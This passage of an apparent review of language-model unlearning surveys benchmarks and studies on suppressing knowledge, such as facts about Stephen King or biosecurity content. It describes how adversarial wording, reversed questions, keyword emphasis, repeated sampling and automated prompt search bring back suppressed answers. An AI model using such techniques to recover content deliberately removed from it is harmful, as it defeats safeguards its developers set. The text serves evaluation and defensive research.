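The test passages removed nearly all of the requested text, but also most of the other works. For Llama 3.1 8B, both reductions were 100%, and accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell by 37.6 points. Qwen3 8B stopped reciting the songs and books and also lost much of its knowledge of them. Its accuracy on questions about their content fell by 21.9 points from 34.7%.

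### The same documents under three methods

Jha and colleagues then used the same forget sets with two more unlearning methods, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL takes the predictions of a frozen copy of the model, lowers the score of the correct next word, and trains the model to match the result. Each cell gives the average reduction over three models, first for requested works and then for other works.

| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
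|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, early training text | 10.5% / 18.7% | 98.2% / 83.5% | 32.8% / 35.5% |
| BM25, late training text | 6.8% / 20.1% | 92.9% / 86.5% | 37.4% / 48.2% |
| Exact matching, late training text | 7.9% / 20.6% | 84.5% / 79.0% | 34.8% / 44.3% |
| The test passages themselves | 100.0% / 84.9% | 100.0% / 84.1% | 67.5% / 66.1% |

The first row shows that the same retrieved documents can appear nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on the model. RMU's 32.8% is an average of 97.0% for Llama 3.1 and almost no change for the other two models. Llama 3.1's suppression came with an average loss of 38.5 points in general ability.

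Some of the contrast probably comes from the strength of training. SimNPO made one pass through the data and the other two methods made two. Its loss also suggests a reason why retrieved text had so little effect. With the settings Jha and colleagues used, it is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\log \sigma(2\bar{\ell}),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average training loss per token of the text to suppress. If $\bar{p} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}$ is the typical probability of each token, the strength of the push is

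$$\frac{2\bar{p}^2}{1+\bar{p}^2}.$$

For memorised lyrics with $\bar{p} = 0.8$ this is 0.78, but for ordinary prose with $\bar{p} = 0.1$ it is about 0.02. A search for a song returns many passages that only mention or partly quote it, and SimNPO would barely train on them. UNDIAL instead lowers the correct word's score by the same amount in every passage. This explanation fits the results, though Jha and colleagues did not test it.

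None of the combinations was selective. Jha and colleagues suggest that works share so much text that suppressing one affects the others. This would fit the results for SimNPO with the test passages, where the reduction in other works was 99.5% for songs and 66.9% for books, since songs share more stock phrases. But 50 requests seem unlikely to overlap with nearly every memorised passage in thousands of other songs. The models may instead have learned to stop continuing lyrics in general. The retain set came from Wikipedia, so training never rewarded them for reproducing songs outside the request. Adding lyrics from other songs to the retain set would help test this.

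CleanSlate did not include synthetic forget sets, so it does not show whether generated text would be more selective than real documents. However, it shows that real documents are an unreliable baseline, because their apparent quality depends on the method that uses them.

### How much text is enough?

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested whether unlearning needs the whole forget set. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that gives nearly the same result as the whole. On WMDP and MUSE, they found that a random 5% of the forget set could match the full set, whether they used RMU or NPO. More elaborate ways of choosing the 5% gave similar results.

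Smaller forget sets need more training passes. In the biosecurity experiment, which used Zephyr 7B and averaged five random samples, RMU normally makes one pass through the full set. With 1% of the data, it took more than 70 passes for the model to forget as much. Seventy passes through 1% of the data cover 0.7 times as much text as one full pass, so a smaller set reduces the work of collecting documents but requires about the same amount of computation.

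Pal and colleagues trace the effect to keywords. Training on keywords extracted from the forget set accounted for much of the forgetting, which suggests that a few important terms cause most of it. This gives some support to short lists like PURGE's, at least for a topic with a distinctive vocabulary.

It also weakens claims based on the size of a forget set. BiForget used half as many chunks as the Harry Potter novels, but a random half of the novels might have worked as well. A fair test of curation would compare the curated set with a random sample of the same size, trained for the same number of updates.

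The choice of text still matters. Every random sample came from documents that already suited the benchmark, whereas the 20,000 key facts about biosecurity that Zhu and colleagues generated left Llama 3's accuracy almost unchanged under RMU (71.2%, against 71.0% before). A small sample of suitable text can therefore work better than a large amount of unsuitable text. Pal and colleagues also found that models trained on the small samples might be more vulnerable to relearning, in which further training restores the forgotten content.

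An engineer also shouldn't expect 5% of the facts about King to be enough. WMDP tests a whole field, and disrupting a few central concepts can lower accuracy on many of its questions. Facts about a person probably depend less on one another. Training on King's pen name may do little to suppress his birthplace, so a forget set about him should cover both.

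## Does the suppression hold on real queries?

Suppression usually holds when someone rewords a question. It is much less reliable when they ask the question in reverse, and a prompt that stresses the right words can bring back a large share of the missing answers. The experiments on RWKU, GONE, PURGE and BiForget used questions that researchers or language models wrote for a test, with no queries logged from real users, so their scores do not show how often an ordinary user would still get an answer about King.

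### How close the tests are to the training

A typical probe is a tidy sentence about one fact, with an answer a few words long. A real user might instead type "whats that book with the clown in the sewer", ask for something similar to read next, and then ask whether the author ever used another name.

Training and test questions also often come from the same source. For GONE, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the direct questions for training and all the other questions for testing from the same triplets. PURGE is somewhat better, because the target model wrote its training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions. But both sets belong to RWKU and cover the same people, and GPT-4 also wrote the forbidden lists. If language models favour the same few facts about a person, the test questions will mostly be about facts that training already covered.

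Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Thaker and colleagues, who call unlearning benchmarks "weak measures of progress" in its title. According to Xu and colleagues, the paper showed that benchmarks can overstate or understate forgetting because their forget sets do not match what the model knows. They also cite it for the point that TOFU's fixed templates can miss a model's ability to answer paraphrased questions.

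### Blanks and adversarial wording

RWKU tests each target with three kinds of probe, so it shows whether suppression on one kind extends to the others. Jin and colleagues applied several methods to Llama 3 8B, unlearning one person at a time and averaging the results over 100 people. Before unlearning, the model scored 85.9 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, 76.4 on plain questions and 77.7 on adversarial probes. Because these starting scores differ, the table also gives the share of the original score that remained after unlearning.

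| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Plain questions | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to behave as if it had forgotten | 26.2 (31%) | 1.9 (2%) | 10.3 (13%) |
| Refusal training | 72.7 (85%) | 13.4 (18%) | 22.8 (29%) |
| NPO | 33.4 (39%) | 21.0 (27%) | 24.8 (32%) |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 (46%) | 31.6 (41%) | 46.7 (60%) |
| DPO | 46.3 (54%) | 38.5 (50%) | 41.6 (54%) |

With every method, the model leaked least on plain questions. The gap between plain questions and blanks was widest for refusal training and much smaller for DPO, but DPO left about half of the original score on every kind of probe.

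The pattern was less regular on Phi-3. Refusal training had almost no effect on any kind of probe. The instruction to forget lowered the adversarial score from 55.8 to 32.2 and the plain score from 47.4 to 34.6, so the model then leaked less on the adversarial probes, which were supposed to be harder.

Of the nine adversarial techniques, Jin and colleagues found four especially effective on Llama 3: a request or command before the question, an encouraging phrase after it, a choice of answers, and a reversed question. Some of these are hardly attacks; one sample probe adds "Please, could you inform me:" to a question about where King was born, as any polite user might. If courtesy is enough to weaken the suppression, an ordinary user could get the answer by accident.

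The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the prompt contains the right answer. In one sample, the question is which of three awards King has not received, and the options are two horror and fantasy prizes and the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model with no knowledge of King could work out the answer from the kind of novelist that usually wins each prize, or guess it.

Jin and colleagues also measured the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, on fragments about each person. Gradient ascent on biographies the model had written more than halved its score on plain questions, but raised this loss only from 226.7 to 258.6. Gradient ascent on passages from the person's Wikipedia page raised it to 1,640.9. Part of that rise was general damage, since the loss on unrelated fragments also more than tripled. Still, the small change after training on synthetic text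 suggests that a model may stop answering questions about King but still be able to continue a sentence from an article about him.

### Reversed questions and chains of facts

Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions and kept every other type for testing. Their main measure is one minus the overlap with the correct answer, but the table gives the overlap itself, so lower numbers mean less leakage. Their own method, NEDS, combines NPO on the target fact with ordinary training on closely related facts to protect them.

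| Model and method | Direct | Reworded | Reversed | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.926 | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.764 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.365 | 0.405 | 0.791 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.636 | 0.418 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.222 |
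| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.270 | 0.002 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.001 |

Rewording the questions made little difference. On both models, the scores for direct and reworded questions stayed within 0.05 of each other after training, although neither model had seen the new wording during unlearning. This is more encouraging than one would expect from the criticism of TOFU's templates. However, DeepSeek-V3 wrote both versions, and its paraphrases may be closer to the original questions than another writer's would be.

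Reversed questions were a much more serious weakness. After gradient ascent, Mistral had almost stopped answering direct questions, but its score on reversed ones was slightly higher than before unlearning. With NPO, Llama 3 lost more than half of its direct answers but only about an eighth of its reversed ones. Both loss functions act only on the answers to direct questions, so they do not cover reversed ones. Even NEDS, which suppressed direct answers completely, left considerable leakage on reversed questions.

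This matters for King because people often ask about an author by starting from a book. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" is probably a more common query than many questions that begin with King's name. An engineer can at least add reversed questions to the training set, but should hold out a separate set of them for testing.

The results for multi-step questions are harder to interpret. Mistral scored only 0.418 on them before unlearning, even though Dahal and colleagues had tried to keep only probes that the models could answer, so much of what looks like forgetting is questions it already got wrong. A model can also miss a multi-step question by failing to recall any one of the facts involved. If it recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will recall all the facts for a two-step question 81% of the time and for a three-step question 73% of the time. A wrong answer after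 unlearning may therefore reflect the loss of a fact that nobody meant to suppress, or poorer reasoning.

After NPO, Llama 3 kept 67% of its original score on multi-step questions but only 39% on direct questions. In some cases, the model seems to have reasoned with a fact that it would no longer state when asked directly. Shortcuts and guesses may account for part of the gap, but an engineer who tested only direct questions would miss the gap entirely.

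### Other languages, supplied text and long conversations

RWKU includes adversarial questions in French, German and Spanish, but Jin and colleagues do not list them among the most effective techniques. One sample asks in Spanish which US state Stephen King was born in and requests the answer in English. A Spanish speaker would normally want the answer in Spanish. "Maine" is the same in both languages, but the Spanish title of *The Shining* is *El resplandor*, which an English forbidden list would not match.

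Studies of unlearning across languages are hard to compare. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, point out that the main shared testing framework covers only English and that other studies use different datasets and measures. One group used Google Translate to put TOFU into nine other languages, while others used translated web articles or exam questions. Bronec and Helcl plan a common benchmark of real facts and invented personal details, with human checks on the translations. Their first languages include Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can largely understand each other, and Greek, which has its own script. The results should show whether suppression spreads more easily between similar languages.

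Users can also supply the missing content themselves. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this limits what any unlearning method can achieve. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger. The model retains the concept of a cat, along with "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about it again.

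The argument applies even to a model retrained without any documents about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues therefore conclude that developers who want to prevent dangerous uses also need to filter prompts and answers. They present no experiments. A one-line definition is enough to restore the concept of a tiger, but a field of laboratory practice would need more than that. How easily a user could restore real expertise depends on how much of it fits into a prompt and how well the model can reason from it.

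They also limit their argument to content that a model should not help anyone with, and exclude privacy. The distinction matters for King because if a user pastes in his biography and asks where he was born, the model reveals nothing the user did not already have. A test should count such answers separately from leakage, since the model can read them in the prompt without remembering them. RWKU's closest probes supply a background sentence or another question with its answer. These additions give related facts but usually not the answer being tested, so the probes test whether a hint helps the model recall what it knows.

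The probes in RWKU and GONE are single prompts, so they don't test long conversations. In a conversation, the user may mention several of King's books, rephrase a question after a refusal, and ask for more detail about something the model has just written. Each of these steps resembles a technique that increased leakage in a single prompt or gives the model another chance to answer. Leakage over a whole conversation is therefore probably higher than the single-prompt scores, but we can't estimate how much higher from these experiments.

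### Prompts that bring answers back

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied why a model answers the same question differently after unlearning. They estimated how much each word of a question contributed to the answer before and after unlearning. Their tests covered six unlearning methods, three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and questions about BBC news, the Harry Potter books and biosecurity.

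When a model still answered a news question correctly after unlearning, it relied on largely the same keywords as before in 70% of cases, compared with 35% when it no longer answered correctly. The difference was smaller for Harry Potter (50% against 28%) and slight for biosecurity (24% against 18%), where the multiple-choice format probably affects the answer more than the wording does. Zhang and colleagues infer that unlearning works mainly by weakening the connection between certain words in the question and the right answer.

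They then added wording that drew the model's attention to those keywords, without changing its weights. The next table shows the share of lost answers that returned, averaged over the six methods. For comparison, it includes an earlier approach that samples several answers to the original question.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Emphasis on keywords |
|---|---|---|
| News | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter | 15.3% | 30.7% |
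| Biosecurity | 31.3% | 54.4% |

The averages combine very different results for different methods. On news questions, emphasis recovered 9.5% of the answers that RMU had suppressed. It recovered 83.3% of the answers suppressed by a method that trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

The biosecurity figure is the least convincing. Zhang and colleagues tried more than one form of emphasis per question, and apparently counted an answer as recovered if any of them worked. With four options, four independent guesses would include the right one 68% of the time ($1 - 0.75^4$). Chance matters much less for the open questions about news and Harry Potter, so those results are better evidence. The experiment also used the original model to find the keywords, which outsiders can seldom access.

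Even so, the extra wording supplied no new facts. The models could produce the missing answers from knowledge they still held, so the training had suppressed those answers without removing them. Ordinary users sometimes add emphasis too. Someone who gets a wrong figure for a pay rise might reply that they meant the nurses in Scotland, repeating the word that the model had stopped using.

Xu and colleagues tested BiForget against a stronger attack, which searches automatically for prompt text that makes a model comply. They report that models trained on BiForget's data answered fewer biosecurity and cybersecurity questions correctly under this attack than models trained on the other forget sets. The advantage over the textbook may only reflect how much the models knew before the attack, since the textbook had left much more knowledge intact under two of the three methods. The comparison with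 the WMDP documents is fairer because accuracy without an attack, averaged over both topics and all three methods, was nearly the same for the two forget sets (28.7% with WMDP and 28.2% with BiForget).

BiForget's forget set contains responses to prompts designed to get around safety training, which might explain the advantage. The test used a different kind of attack, so some of the resistance seems to have transferred. But Xu and colleagues did not repeat the test without those responses, and other differences between the forget sets could also be responsible.

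### Does penalising whole answers suppress the concept?

PURGE lowered Phi-3's average score on adversarial probes from 0.601 to 0.481, apparently across 20 people. This 20% drop is close to the 19% drop on plain questions, so PURGE's effect seems to depend little on how a question is worded. NPO suppressed more overall, but its effect weakened from 51% on plain questions to 39% on adversarial ones.

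Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that because PURGE penalises the whole answer, the model learns to avoid the contexts in which forbidden words appear as well as the words themselves. If they are right, a short list could suppress much more than its 50 entries, and gaps in the probes would matter less.

The training algorithm works partly in this way, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If "It was *Carrie*, in 1974" scores 0, training makes "1974" less likely along with "Carrie". Words such as "was" also appear in rewarded answers, so the effects on them largely cancel out, but "1974" may appear only in penalised ones. Over many groups, training should therefore suppress words that tend to accompany the forbidden ones.

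But the same rule also rewards any answer that conveys the fact in other words. "The novel about a telekinetic schoolgirl" gets the full reward if it contains none of the list's entries, and training then makes this description more likely. The penalty spreads to words that occur beside an entry, but not necessarily to other phrases with the same meaning.

The published answers support both sides.

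| Question | Original Phi-3 | After PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Title of King's first published novel | *Carrie* | *The Sun Also Rises* |
| Pen name of the mastermind behind *The Stand* | Richard Bachman | Stephen King |
| Year in which King received a medal for his contribution to American letters | 2003 | 2012 |
| Show on which Marie Osmond made her television debut | *The Andy Williams Show* | *The Mike Douglas Show* |
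| "Cynthia Ann Crawford … is an American ___" | model | actress |
| Cindy Crawford's line of beauty products | Meaningful Beauty | Crawford Cosmetics |

Two rows favour the broader claim. A list of names and titles probably wouldn't include the year 2003, and the instructions for making the list rule out generic words like "model", yet both answers changed. This could be the wider suppression that Zaradoukas and colleagues describe, but training might also have made the model less accurate about these people in general.

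The question that produced the pen name, however, does not mention King, so the model must have connected *The Stand* with him to give that answer. That connection, one of the most basic facts about King, survived the training. The false title shows only that *Carrie* is no longer the model's first answer when someone asks for his debut novel.

RWKU's scoring hides the failure because it measures only how many words a reply shares with the expected answer. "Stephen King" shares none with "Richard Bachman", so it scores 0, the best possible result for unlearning. *The Mike Douglas Show* scores 0.5 because it shares "The" and "Show" with the correct title, although it reveals nothing about Osmond's debut. Zhang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers because they had found that word overlap often misjudged whether two answers meant the same thing.

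The results by attack type add less than they seem to. Zaradoukas and colleagues call PURGE robust against eight of the nine techniques, but they compare it with the original model, so a technique seems to count if leakage fell at all. On average, about 80% of the original score remained. They also told the original model, with no extra training, to behave as if it had forgotten the person, and it scored 0.484 on the adversarial probes, practically the same as PURGE. The instruction hardly helped on plain questions, so PURGE did achieve something more. But a fall of this size on the adversarial probes is not enough to show that a concept has gone.

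Other parts of the paper are more cautious than the broader claim. Besides the problem with paraphrases, Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that missing concepts may lead to incomplete forgetting. They also refer to whole chains of reasoning in their argument, but leave tests on reasoning models to future work. On balance, the evidence supports some spread to neighbouring words and new phrasings, but not suppression of the whole concept.

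A better test would need no new training. An engineer could divide the test questions by whether the expected answer is on the forbidden list. If scores fell by a similar amount in both groups, that would support the broader claim. If only the listed answers became rarer, the suppression would not extend beyond the list. Zaradoukas and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### A sounder test

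To learn how an unlearned model will behave in use, an engineer should hold out whole types of question from training, as Dahal and colleagues did, and some facts as well. If the training questions cover King's birthplace and his first novel, the test might ask about his pen name and his marriage. Those questions would show whether suppression extends to facts outside the training set, whereas rewording the training questions would only show whether it survives paraphrase.

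A different generator should write some of the test questions, and people should write the rest. A second language model will not repeat all the patterns of the first, but both may tend to produce neat questions about well-known facts. Questions written by people can also be unlike real queries. Experts wrote WMDP's 4,157 questions as a multiple-choice exam, and few people talk to a chatbot that way. It would be more useful to give volunteers a situation, such as looking for a novel they half remember, and let them type whatever they like.

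Each question also needs several attempts. Many tests record only the answer that a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. In normal use, a chatbot chooses with some randomness. If a forbidden answer has probability $p$ on each attempt, it will appear at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a suppressed answer has probability $p = 0.02$ of appearing in each sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k = 50$ independent samples is 64%. Such answers are common. Repeated sampling in the study by Zhang and colleagues recovered between 15% and 34% of the answers that had apparently been removed.

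In the NEDS results, Llama 3's replies suggest a much cleaner division between forgotten and retained facts than its probabilities do, which is another reason to look beyond a single answer. On direct questions, its replies had no overlap with the forgotten answers. But when Dahal and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to correct answers, the separation score was only 0.660, where 0.5 is chance. A retained answer was more probable than a forgotten one in only about two-thirds of pairs.

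A model can pass every probe in a small test and still leak. If it passes all $n$ independent probes, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. RWKU has about 66 probes per person, which gives a bound of 4.4%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 probes, and at that rate a service that received a million questions about King could still leak a thousand times. The real uncertainty is greater, because many probes test the same fact and so are not independent.

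Leakage can also depend on model size. Zaradoukas and colleagues applied PURGE to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and leakage after unlearning rose with each increase in size. They conclude that unlearning is harder in larger models. Larger models also contain more information about famous people before unlearning, which could produce the same trend. Either way, a good result on a small model is a poor guide to how a large one will perform, so the engineer should test the model that people will use.

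Finally, the engineer must decide how to combine the scores. The stricter version of the risk measure from Feng and colleagues counts only the kind of query with the most leakage. For Llama 3 after NPO, the four GONE scores were 0.365, 0.405, 0.791 and 0.594, so the worst case is 0.791. If all four kinds of query were equally common, the average would be 0.54. If 97% of queries were direct and each of the other kinds made up 1%, it would be 0.37.

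The worst case is the right figure for someone determined to get the answer. For ordinary users the average is more relevant, but it depends on how often people ask each kind of question, which generated probes don't show. Logged queries would supply those proportions, even if privacy rules allowed the provider to release only the counts for each kind.

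## What else is suppressed, and can the probe set itself do harm?

Unlearning often suppresses harmless answers along with the forbidden ones. If "Maine" is on the forbidden list for Stephen King, the model may stop naming the state when someone asks about its capital or its coast. The probe set can also do harm, because it collects the true and false statements a model generates about a person in one file.

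### How "Maine" disappears from other answers

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) uses the example of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian born in Florence. After unlearning him, a model should no longer connect him with Florence but should keep all its other information about the city. This is difficult because answers about Varchi and answers about Florence depend on some of the same weights.

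A toy model with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the score for answering "Maine" is the sum of a number $b$, shared by every question that asks for an American state, and a number specific to each question. At the start, $b$ is 1 and each question's own number is 2. The total is 3, which gives "Maine" a probability of $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. The engineer then trains on the question about King's birthplace until its total is −3 and the probability is 5%.

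The forget loss depends only on the total, so training lowers both numbers equally. $b$ falls from 1 to −2, and the birthplace question's own number falls from 2 to −1. The question about which state has Augusta as its capital keeps its own number of 2, but its total falls to 0. If the engineer also trains the model to keep answering the Augusta question, $b$ falls only to −1.

| Training questions | King's birthplace | State capital Augusta | Acadia National Park |
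|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| King only | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| King and Augusta | 5% | 95% | 73% |

The contrasting example fully protects the Augusta question. It also halves the damage to the question about which state contains Acadia, though that question was not in the training data.

PURGE provides no such contrast, because all its training questions concern the target. If "Carrie" is on the list, no training example shows that "Carrie Fisher" is a good answer to a question about who played Princess Leia. Adding that question would make things worse if the same rule scored it, because the right answer would earn a reward of 0, so questions about knowledge the model should keep need a separate reward.

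Unlearning can also suppress words that are not on the list. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out that only the last word of "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*" carries the fact, but a reward for the whole answer acts on every word. Zhang and colleagues, who used emphasis to bring back lost answers, blame such indiscriminate penalties for severe general damage.

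KARU, the method that Xu, Qu and colleagues propose, scores individual tokens instead. This made Llama 3 8B forget more under both reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, PPO and GRPO. But the model's RWKU score on neighbouring knowledge rose from 61.4 to 63.9 under PPO and fell from 71.9 to 70.4 under GRPO. Sparing the common words may not help much when the answer to a neighbouring question needs the forbidden word itself.

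Unlearning can also damage answers to questions worded like those in the forget set. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared questions about people in the target's profession, questions about people closely linked to the target, and questions that were about unrelated people but worded like those in the forget set. Performance dropped most on the similarly worded questions. Unlearning the answer to "When was Stephen King born?" can therefore damage the answer to "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

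To find such questions, Chang and Lee replace names with a placeholder and count the edits that turn one question into another:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

Changing "When was X born?" to "Where was X born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 17 characters, so the similarity is 0.88.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests a reason for this pattern. It reports that unlearning suppressed the stock phrases in answers more than the names and other facts. The KARU experiments showed the opposite, with the largest changes at the words that carry the fact. The difference may come from the data, since the questions in the relearning study follow rigid patterns and their answers repeat the same phrases. Varying the wording of the forget questions is a simple precaution in either case.

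### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just et al., NeurIPS 2025) looks for knowledge holes, which are failures on harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning. Three of the models tested had unlearned 50 harmful samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons, and a fourth had unlearned biosecurity papers from WMDP.

To create questions near the forgotten content, the researchers had a language model take keywords from the forget set and write harmless questions about them. For instance, the word "mix" in a bomb recipe could lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. The researchers did not select these "adjacent" questions by how badly the unlearned model answered them.

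They also searched more widely for what they call latent holes, and this time they selected for failure:

1. Llama 2 7B wrote new questions, starting from the adjacent questions and others based on the retain set.
2. The unlearned model answered them, and a judge model scored the results. A valid question with a gibberish answer earned the maximum reward of 10, and better answers earned less.
3. Reinforcement learning taught Llama 2 to write more questions that earned high rewards, with a bonus for variety.
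4. The researchers kept only the questions that had earned 10. From these they removed invalid questions, questions that the forget set could answer, and near-duplicates.

The table shows the share of answers that received the lowest quality score, 1 out of 10. Before unlearning, no more than 1% of answers in any set received that score.

| Unlearning method | Adjacent questions | Latent questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
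|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The 98.7% failure rate is 74 out of 75 questions, which the researchers had filtered from 1,627 that RMU's model had already failed. It shows that the failures recur when someone asks the same questions again, but not that the model fails on nearly all harmless questions. Even if a model failed on only one harmless question in a thousand, a long enough search could fill a test set with failures.

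RMU's latent questions were also close in topic to the forgotten papers, covering subjects such as vaccines, viral genetics and diagnostics. With the other methods, the search reached more distant subjects, including cooking, folklore and entertainment. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, one model answered a question about recognising edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here".

The adjacent questions give a better idea of the usual damage near a target, although they too cover only subjects that share keywords with the forget set. A failure rate of 32% to 75% is serious, and it barely shows in the MMLU scores.

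The damage to neighbouring knowledge depends heavily on how long training runs. At step 600 of LLMU, 4% of responses to the harmful prompts were still harmful, and only 0.6% of adjacent questions drew the lowest score. By step 740 the harmful responses had disappeared, but that share of adjacent questions had risen to 38.5%. An engineer who insists on no leaks about King may therefore do most of the damage at the very end of training. Even at step 600, however, the search found questions that drew very poor answers.

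The failure rates also depend on how the weights are updated. The main experiments with LLMU trained only an adapter. When Ko and colleagues updated all the weights at a lower learning rate, the failure rates fell to 21–24% for adjacent questions and 58–61% for latent ones.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that also process images. It builds its test questions from both the phrases and the sentence patterns in the forget set, which fits Chang and Lee's finding about wording.

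### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether a model can lose one use of a concept and keep another. Its dataset contains 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation. One example pairs a request for a script that steals user data with a question about how to protect such data. GPT-3.5 generated the harmful answers, and GPT-5 generated harmless ones of similar length and structure.

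They first fine-tuned each model on both sides of every pair, then applied four unlearning methods, with the harmful answers as the forget set and the harmless answers as the retain set. GPT-5.4 scored answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The separation is the average help score minus the average harm score, so higher is better.

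| Version of the model | Llama 3.1 8B: harm | Llama: help | Llama: separation | Qwen 2.5 3B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned on both sides | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Then gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
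| *For comparison: trained on the harmless side only* | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Gradient ascent made Llama about as harmless as it had been originally, but also made it unhelpful on harmless questions. RMU did best on both models but reached only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful answers. The larger Qwen 2.5 32B reached 0.53 with RMU.

Kale and Harris also trained the original models on the harmless answers and refusals for all the harmful prompts. Separation was 0.43 for Llama and 0.34 for the small Qwen model, higher than with any unlearning method. However, this training had the advantage of explicit refusals, and the experiment does not show whether the models could still produce the harmful content under attack.

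Every method had an exact harmless counterpart for each thing it was supposed to forget, so a shortage of contrasting examples cannot explain the poor results. But the experiment didn't test an unpaired retain set, so it can't show how much the pairing helped. The scores may be too high, because the test questions come from the training answers and a model could partly tell the material to forget from its harmless counterparts by the styles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. On the other hand, the researchers did not tune the methods' settings, which may have lowered the scores. They describe the scores as averages over three runs in one place and as single runs in another, so small differences between methods mean little.

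### Which retain examples help?

For the question "In which state was Stephen King born?", an engineer could protect three kinds of neighbouring knowledge.

| What the retain question shares | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden word | Which state has Augusta as its capital? | Maine |
| The wording | In which state was Mark Twain born? | Missouri |
| A connection with King | Who directed the 1976 film of *Carrie*? | Brian De Palma |

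A common source of neighbours is too narrow to supply all three. For each target, *Opt-Out* (2024) picks ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and receive links back. This rules out Maine, which is not a person. Bushipaka and colleagues also object to requiring links in both directions, because Varchi's page links to Florence but Florence's page does not link to him. They recommend mixing directly linked subjects with people in the same profession.

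They also recommend against matching each forget example with one retain example. Their data had 98 forget examples and 1,801 retain examples, so one-to-one matching would use only about 5% of the retain set in each pass. They prefer going through the whole retain set and pairing each person's forget questions with that person's own neighbours.

In the clearest direct comparison, neighbours helped slightly more than general text. The score on neighbouring knowledge was 0.690 before unlearning. When Li and colleagues replaced questions about a person's neighbours with Wikipedia text, the score after unlearning fell from 0.584 to 0.564 under one method and from 0.616 to 0.603 under another. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) also reports that retain examples close in meaning to the forget set work better than examples typical of the retain set as a whole.

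More general text does not seem to be a substitute. *RA²* (2026) cut the retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 while showing the model the same total number of examples, and the MMLU score barely changed (56.6 against 56.0). Scores on one test of knowledge near the target rose from 41.8 to 51.8, while scores on another fell from 56.3 to 48.4. General text also failed to protect unrequested songs in CleanSlate.

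KARU shows the closest neighbours to the model more often. It ranks retain examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's internal representations and gives each a weight:

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples that receive extra weight. If $\beta = 2$ and $m = 100$, the nearest example appears almost three times as often as a distant one, and the fiftieth appears twice as often. On RWKU, this weighting raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO, while forgetting hardly changed. The original model had scored 87.6, so the weighting recovered about a quarter of the loss.

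Retain questions worded like the forget questions may give wider protection. Chang and Lee found that such questions protected others of the same form, and protected the remaining knowledge at least as well as other retain sets did. The engineer can write them by putting other people's names into the forget questions, then keep only those that the original model answers correctly.

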